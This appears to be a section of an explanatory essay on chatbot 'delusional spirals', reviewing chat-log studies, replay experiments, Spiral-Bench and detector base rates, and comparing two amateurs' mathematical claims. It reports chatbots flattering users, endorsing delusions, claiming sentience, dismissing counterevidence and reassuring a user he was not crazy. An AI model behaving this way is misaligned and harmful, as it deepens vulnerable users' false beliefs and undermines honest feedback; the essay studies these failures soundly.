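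The moral judgements had shifted even further two weeks later, so a lasting change isn't proof of learning. Counting how many people changed their minds isn't enough either. In *Understanding and Supporting Online Discussion with Opinionated Chatbots*, Song and colleagues (2026) found that 59 percent of people shifted their opinion after talking to a chatbot that opposed them, compared with 31 percent for a balanced one. They also trusted the opposing chatbot less. It may have given people reasons they hadn't considered, or it may just have pushed harder.

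The conspiracy experiment provides better evidence of learning because someone checked the chatbot's claims. According to Scimex's *EXPERT REACTION*, a professional fact-checker rated 99.2 percent of them true, 0.8 percent misleading and none false. Researchers could also check a chatbot's claims about an open question, such as who wrote the letter.

The chatbot's claims can be accurate and still be selective, because its task was to refute the theory. It might also have been able to find true facts that supported the theory. This matters less if the theory is so weak that a fair search would find almost nothing in its favour, but the letter's owner can't assume that either side of her question is that weak.

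If a chatbot talked her out of her theory, she could ask another to make the strongest case that the politician did write the letter, and have someone check the claims on both sides. She would have good reason to change her mind if the case that he didn't write it held up and the case that he did relied on mistakes. If both cases held up, the first chatbot might have changed her mind only because she heard its side first.

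## What do transcripts of real spirals show?

Most of the conversations in these experiments lasted only minutes. Allan Brooks talked to ChatGPT about his mathematical theory for three weeks. He wrote 90,000 words and ChatGPT wrote more than a million, according to DT Next's *Chatbots can go into a delusional spiral. Here’s how it happens*, a reprint of a New York Times investigation. Nobody could ethically put a volunteer through that, so the evidence about long spirals has to come from existing transcripts.

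### Nineteen people's chat histories

Moore and colleagues collected 19 sets of logs. Some came from a survey, run from September 2025 to January 2026, for people who felt that a chatbot had harmed them. Others came through the Human Line Project, a support group for such people, and journalists referred some participants whose stories they had investigated. Brooks helped put the researchers in touch with participants. The logs contain 391,562 messages in 4,761 conversations. Half of the conversations had 14 messages or fewer, but the longest had 5,067, and one person's logs account for 31 percent of all the messages.

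After reading samples of the logs, the researchers defined 28 codes for user and chatbot behaviours. A language model, Gemini 3 Flash, then read each message along with the three before it and scored how well each code fitted, from 0 to 10. A code counted as present if it scored at least 7, or 9 for some codes. To check the results, three people judged each message in a small sample without seeing the model's scores. The table shows some of the chatbots' behaviours, with every participant given equal weight.

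| What the chatbot did | Average share of its messages | Sampled flags that most human raters upheld |
|---|---|---|
| Praised or encouraged the user | 65.0% | 15 of 18 |
| Ascribed grand significance to the user or their ideas | 37.5% | 4 of 13 |
| Restated the user's ideas | 36.3% | 3 of 9 |
| Endorsed a delusion | 29.4% | 9 of 12 |
| Claimed or implied that it was sentient | 21.2% | 13 of 14 |

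Restating the user's ideas is the closest of these to an echo, because the definition excludes replies that add much new content. After restating an idea, the chatbots often exaggerated its significance. One told a user that their insight was "exactly the kind of thing that becomes multibillion-dollar IP".

The raters upheld only about a third of the flags for restatement and grand significance. If that held throughout the logs, the true figure for each would be about 12 percent. But the samples are tiny, and the raters often disagreed about what counts as grand significance. For restatement, the researchers suspect the model may be a better judge than the raters. Neither percentage is reliable as an exact measure.

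### Half of a likelihood ratio

The main problem is that everyone in the sample reported harm, and a more accurate count wouldn't fix that. To use a behaviour as a sign of a spiral, an observer needs its likelihood ratio, or how much more often it occurs in spirals than in conversations where people learn. These logs give only its frequency in spirals.

Suppose 37.5 percent of chatbot messages to spiralling users ascribe grand significance to the user. If 5 percent of messages to learners do the same, one such message favours a spiral with a likelihood ratio of 7.5. If 30 percent do, the ratio is 1.25 and the message is almost worthless as evidence. Restatement is especially hard to interpret, since good teachers also repeat a student's idea to check that they have understood it. Moore and colleagues acknowledge that their codes describe what happened to their participants and can't be used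 to classify a conversation as delusional.

A useful comparison group would be people who talked to the same models about similar subjects, for a similar length of time, and came away knowing more. Without one, even a long conversation isn't clear evidence of a spiral, because people also keep talking to an adviser who is teaching them something.

Moore and colleagues found that some messages were associated with longer conversations. When either side expressed romantic interest, the rest of the conversation was on average more than twice as long as after other messages at the same relative position. When the chatbot claimed to be sentient, the rest was more than 50 percent longer. Claims of grand significance and false claims about the chatbot's abilities were also associated with longer conversations.

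This doesn't show that such messages keep people talking. Halfway through a 1,000-message conversation, 500 messages remain, compared with 50 in a 100-message conversation. If people mostly declare their love in very long conversations, the declarations will seem to prolong conversations even if they have no effect. The researchers say causation could run in either direction.

### Does the chatbot echo the user or itself?

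Comparisons within the logs don't need a group of learners. After a user expressed romantic interest, the odds that the chatbot would do so within the next three messages were 7.4 times the baseline. The chatbot may have been echoing the user, but some people's conversations were full of romance and others had none, which would raise the ratio even if the user's latest message had no effect on the chatbot's replies.

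Mehta and colleagues partly dealt with this by allowing for differences between participants and for what each side had said before. In their model, a delusional message from the user strongly affects the chatbot, but the effect halves within about half a turn. The chatbot's own delusional messages affect its later ones for much longer, with a half-life of 2.5 turns. On average, the chatbot's influence on itself multiplied the odds of a delusional message by about 3, compared with about 1.3 for the user's influence on the chatbot and about 1.5 for the chatbot's influence on the user.

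If this is right, a chatbot may keep supporting a theory mainly because it already has. The letter's owner could then express doubt in message thirty, get the same answer as before, and mistake the chatbot's consistency for independent judgement.

The evidence is weaker than it looks from the number of messages. Mehta and colleagues used logs from the same 19 people, so their results don't independently confirm Moore and colleagues' findings. A conversation that stays on the subject of sentient machines will also contain long runs of delusional messages, whether or not one message causes the next. The labels record what people wrote, not how strongly they believed it. Nobody asked these users for their credences during the conversations, so the tests on the belief path can't be applied to them.

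### Replaying the conversations

An experiment can separate the chatbot's contribution from the user's by giving the same conversation to a different chatbot. *DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock and colleagues, 2026) did this with 589 stretches of conversation from 18 users in the same collection. Each model was given the real conversation up to one of the user's messages and wrote the next reply. The researchers then returned to the original transcript for the next message, so a model's replies never affected what the user wrote. GPT-5.1 judged the replies.

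The table shows how often replies displayed delusional behaviours, which include endorsing a delusion and claiming to be sentient.

| Source of the replies | Delusional behaviours |
|---|---|
| Original transcripts | 86.2% |
| Grok 4.20, without reasoning | 70.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64.1% |
| GPT-4o, run again | 50.3% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 32.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 15.6% |

GPT-4o wrote most of the original replies, yet it did much better when the researchers ran it again. They expected this because they had deliberately chosen stretches where the chatbot had behaved badly. A chatbot's replies vary between attempts, so a second attempt at its worst moments will usually look better. The fall from 86 to 50 percent roughly shows how much choosing harmful conversations can exaggerate how badly a chatbot usually behaves. Some of the fall may have other causes, since the replay left out features of the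 real product, such as memory of earlier conversations.

The fairer measure of progress is therefore the drop from 50.3 percent for GPT-4o to 15.6 percent for GPT-5.4, which is still large. The drop also shows that the users' messages didn't make a delusional reply inevitable. But newer models weren't always better, since GPT-4o did worse than the older GPT-4 Turbo.

Delusional behaviours became more common as conversations grew longer. For GPT-5.4, every 100 additional earlier messages raised the rate by about four percentage points, even after the researchers adjusted for how often the chatbot had already behaved that way. The replay can't show whether a better reply would have changed a user's mind, because the user's next message was already fixed.

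### Simulated users and real chat windows

Real logs are scarce and private, so other researchers have one chatbot play the user and another respond. Unlike mathematical simulations of spirals, these tests produce actual conversations. The best known is Spiral-Bench, which Sam Paech released in 2025. The Decoder's *Spiral-Bench shows which AI models most strongly reinforce users' delusional thinking* describes how it works. Kimi K2 plays a trusting "seeker" in 30 conversations of 20 turns each, on subjects such as conspiracy theories and wild inventions. GPT-5 grades every reply. A model gains points for contradicting harmful statements, calming the user down, changing the subject to something safer or recommending professional help. It loses points for things like flattery, dangerous advice and support for delusions.

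Scores run from 0 to 100, and higher is safer. In the first results, from the summer of 2025, GPT-5, which was grading itself, scored 87 and DeepSeek-R1-0528 scored 22.4. Companies have since replaced both models. The scores may depend on the character that Kimi K2 plays. *AI Induced Psychosis* (2025) found that Claude 4 Sonnet did poorly on Spiral-Bench but quite well with a different set of simulated users.

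A chatbot that contradicted everybody would probably score well on Spiral-Bench, which is another problem for open questions. The benchmark is a reasonable test of whether a chatbot will feed an obvious delusion, but it isn't designed to test whether the chatbot can tell a bad theory from a good one that sounds strange.

Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, adapted Spiral-Bench to check whether such tests reflect what the public sees. Researchers normally reach a chatbot through its API, the connection that software developers use, whereas most people type into a website or app. The team ran 14 of the opening prompts with both ChatGPT-4o and ChatGPT-5, once through the API and once through the chat window, for a total of 56 conversations of 20 turns each. For the chat window, research assistants copied every message across by hand. Two people graded each reply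 for four good behaviours, such as pushing back, and four bad ones, such as escalating the story.

OpenAI offers these API versions for evaluating how the chat models behave, but the two routes gave very different results. ChatGPT-4o showed nearly twice as much bad behaviour through the API as in the chat window, and it referred users to outside help 40 times less often. ChatGPT-5, by contrast, behaved slightly worse in the chat window. ChatGPT-4o still showed about three times as much bad behaviour in the chat window as ChatGPT-5, but even ChatGPT-5 averaged nearly one sycophantic remark per reply there.

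The averages also don't show differences in timing. Both models referred users to help about equally often in the chat window. But ChatGPT-4o's referrals peaked around the fourth turn and then declined, while ChatGPT-5's became more frequent as the conversation went on, presumably when a spiralling user needs them most.

Results also went out of date quickly. When Paech tested ChatGPT-5 through the API in August 2025, bad behaviours outnumbered good ones by about ten to one. In October, on the same 14 prompts, the ratio was roughly reversed. So a published score is weak evidence about what a chatbot told a particular person in a particular month.

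The audit has its own weaknesses. The two human graders agreed only moderately, with a correlation of 0.52 on the overall measures, and its 20-turn conversations are short for a spiral. The simulated user also wasn't always believable. In one conversation it agreed to call a crisis line, then kept chatting while claiming to be in an ambulance and at the hospital, and ChatGPT-5 responded as if this were true.

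### Two amateurs with a mathematical discovery

Transcripts can still help with individual cases, and Brooks's case is useful to compare with Liam Price's. Both were amateurs who believed they had found something new in mathematics with ChatGPT's help, but only Price was right.

What people claim no longer reliably shows whether they are learning or spiralling. Moore and colleagues count a belief as delusional if it is impossible or extremely implausible "relative to shared reality". A few years ago that might have covered anyone who said that a chatbot had helped them settle an old conjecture. That claim is now believable, because AI systems have proved results that mathematicians had tried to prove for decades. Other claims in the logs, such as having invented a way to travel faster than light, are still not believable. Nielsen and Osler distrust content for a different reason. People with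 several different disorders can be convinced that their neighbours are spying on them, so the belief alone doesn't show what is wrong.

Who did the checking is more informative. Expert mathematicians worked through Price's proof, whereas Brooks took his doubts to ChatGPT itself. *Ex-OpenAI researcher dissects one of ChatGPT’s delusional spirals* reports that he had no history of mental illness. According to Futurism, he asked ChatGPT for its honest opinion more than 50 times. When he asked whether he sounded crazy or delusional, it replied, "Not even remotely crazy." Like Roxanne with her gas gauge, he was checking the source only against itself, so fifty answers gave him little more evidence than one.

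The delusion ended when he took the story to another chatbot, Google's Gemini. Longreads' 2025 excerpt from the New York Times investigation explains that Gemini received the whole fantastical scenario in one message, whereas ChatGPT had helped build it piece by piece. This fits the finding that chatbots tend to stay consistent with what they have already written, and is another reason to ask again in a new chat.

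A check is informative only if the idea can fail it. Price had a proof of a specific conjecture, and one invalid step would have made the proof fail. Mathematicians can also translate a proof into a formal language and have a computer check every step, provided they make sure the formal statement matches the original conjecture. Brooks and ChatGPT were developing a theory they called "chronoarithmics", about numbers that interact with time. An idea that loose is hard to refute until someone derives a definite result from it.

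Even a definite result won't help if nobody accepts a failure. In one example from Moore and colleagues' coding guide, a user's method failed to find a factor on its first run. The chatbot replied that this didn't make the idea wrong, because they were "still in Phase 1 of physical verification".

The other thing to look for is how objections are treated. Brooks kept raising doubts, so doubting yourself doesn't prove that you are learning. But when he asked whether he sounded crazy, ChatGPT could reassure him about himself without examining any mathematics. He would have learned more by asking which step was most likely to be wrong. Another participant in the chat-log study gave the chatbot specific evidence against its sentience, including articles, and the chatbot dismissed it.

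The annotating model flagged only 2.7 percent of chatbot messages as explaining away evidence, though it flagged at least five in 16 of the 19 people's logs. Nobody knows how accurate those figures are, because none of the 20 messages in the validation sample for this code met the cutoff. Even an accurate low rate wouldn't be reassuring, because a chatbot that never mentioned counterevidence would also have a low rate.

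Contacting experts isn't enough by itself either. One participant, who believed they had invented a way to see into the future, decided to notify space agencies, and the chatbot flattered them for it. Announcing a discovery is different from asking someone who might reject it to evaluate it, and accepting their verdict.

These two cases can't show how reliable the signs are, since everyone already knew how both had ended. But they suggest what the letter's owner should look for in her own transcript. Sending an archivist the chatbot's summary to confirm would be more like notifying the space agencies, while asking him to examine the letter without telling him her theory, and agreeing beforehand to take a negative answer seriously, would be closer to what happened to Price's proof.

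### Why most alarms would be false

A company with millions of users can't examine every transcript this carefully, so it would need an automatic detector. Suppose 0.1 percent of users are spiralling, and the detector catches 90 percent of them (its sensitivity) and clears 99 percent of everyone else (its specificity).

Out of 100,000 users, 100 are spiralling and the detector flags 90 of them. It also flags 1 percent of the other 99,900, or 999 people. The share of alarms that are right is therefore

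90 / (90 + 999) = 0.083

or about 8 percent. An alarm is strong evidence, with a likelihood ratio of 0.90/0.01, or 90. But the odds that a random user is spiralling start at 1 to 999, and multiplying them by 90 only brings them to about 1 to 11. For half of the alarms to be right, the detector could wrongly flag no more than about 1 in 1,100 of the other users.

A second detector with the same accuracy would help a lot if its errors were independent, because about 89 percent of the users that both detectors flagged would be spiralling. But two detectors that look for flattery in the same transcript would probably make many of the same mistakes.

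The detector in this example is also better than any described so far, including those trained to spot a reversed verdict. Of 280 randomly chosen messages from the logs, Moore and colleagues' annotator flagged 49, and human raters upheld 19 of those flags, or 39 percent. The raters judged that about 9 percent of the messages showed the behaviour. If only 0.1 percent had shown it and the annotator's error rates had stayed the same, fewer than 1 in 100 flags would have been right.

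Some rare things are easier to detect. The annotator flagged 81 messages for suicidal thoughts, and two researchers reviewed all of them and upheld 69 (85 percent), even though such messages made up fewer than 1 in 2,000 user messages. The annotator probably did well because the cutoff was strict and the definition required an explicit statement, such as "I want to die", whereas no single sentence identifies a spiral so clearly.

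False alarms would also be more common for some users than for others. A detector that looks for long, excited conversations about a discovery will rarely flag someone who wants a recipe, but it might often flag an amateur who has really discovered something. Its specificity could be 99 percent across all users but far lower among amateurs with real discoveries, who are the most important group to distinguish from people like Brooks.

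How much false alarms matter depends on what happens after an alarm. Mehta and colleagues say their method is unsuitable for diagnosis, screening or automatic account restrictions. Moore and colleagues recommend theirs only for broad statistics or for choosing which messages people should read, and they suggest that crisis responders could review flagged chats. If 92 percent of alarms are false, the automatic response should be harmless to someone who is learning, such as a suggestion to put the question to someone who hasn't heard the user's theory.

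### What companies say they monitor

AI companies' public statements have mostly addressed distress and emotional use. In August 2025, OpenAI announced changes to help ChatGPT "better detect signs of mental or emotional distress", as DT Next reports. According to Moore and colleagues, OpenAI also said that month that it would pass conversations to human reviewers when a user indicated a risk of physical harm, and it has estimated how many users show signs of problems such as suicidal intentions. Kirgis and colleagues write that OpenAI automatically moves particularly sensitive conversations to models that reason before they answer, but that outsiders cannot test this on a large scale. Anthropic estimated in 2025 that 2.9 percent of conversations with its Claude models were "affective", meaning that people sought things like emotional support or companionship.

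Any of these measures could miss a spiral. Someone who believes they are about to transform mathematics may be delighted and have no interest in companionship. To detect reinforcement, a company would have to measure something closer to its cause, such as how often its chatbot changes its assessment when a user's stated opinion changes, or whether a user's certainty keeps rising without new information.

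Kirgis and colleagues point out that outside researchers have to accept the companies' figures without checking them. Moore and colleagues want companies to share anonymised records with independent researchers, including records of worrying conversations that didn't end in harm. Companies also hold the transcripts of people who talked to a chatbot for weeks and turned out to be right, which would provide the comparison group that the 19 logs lack.
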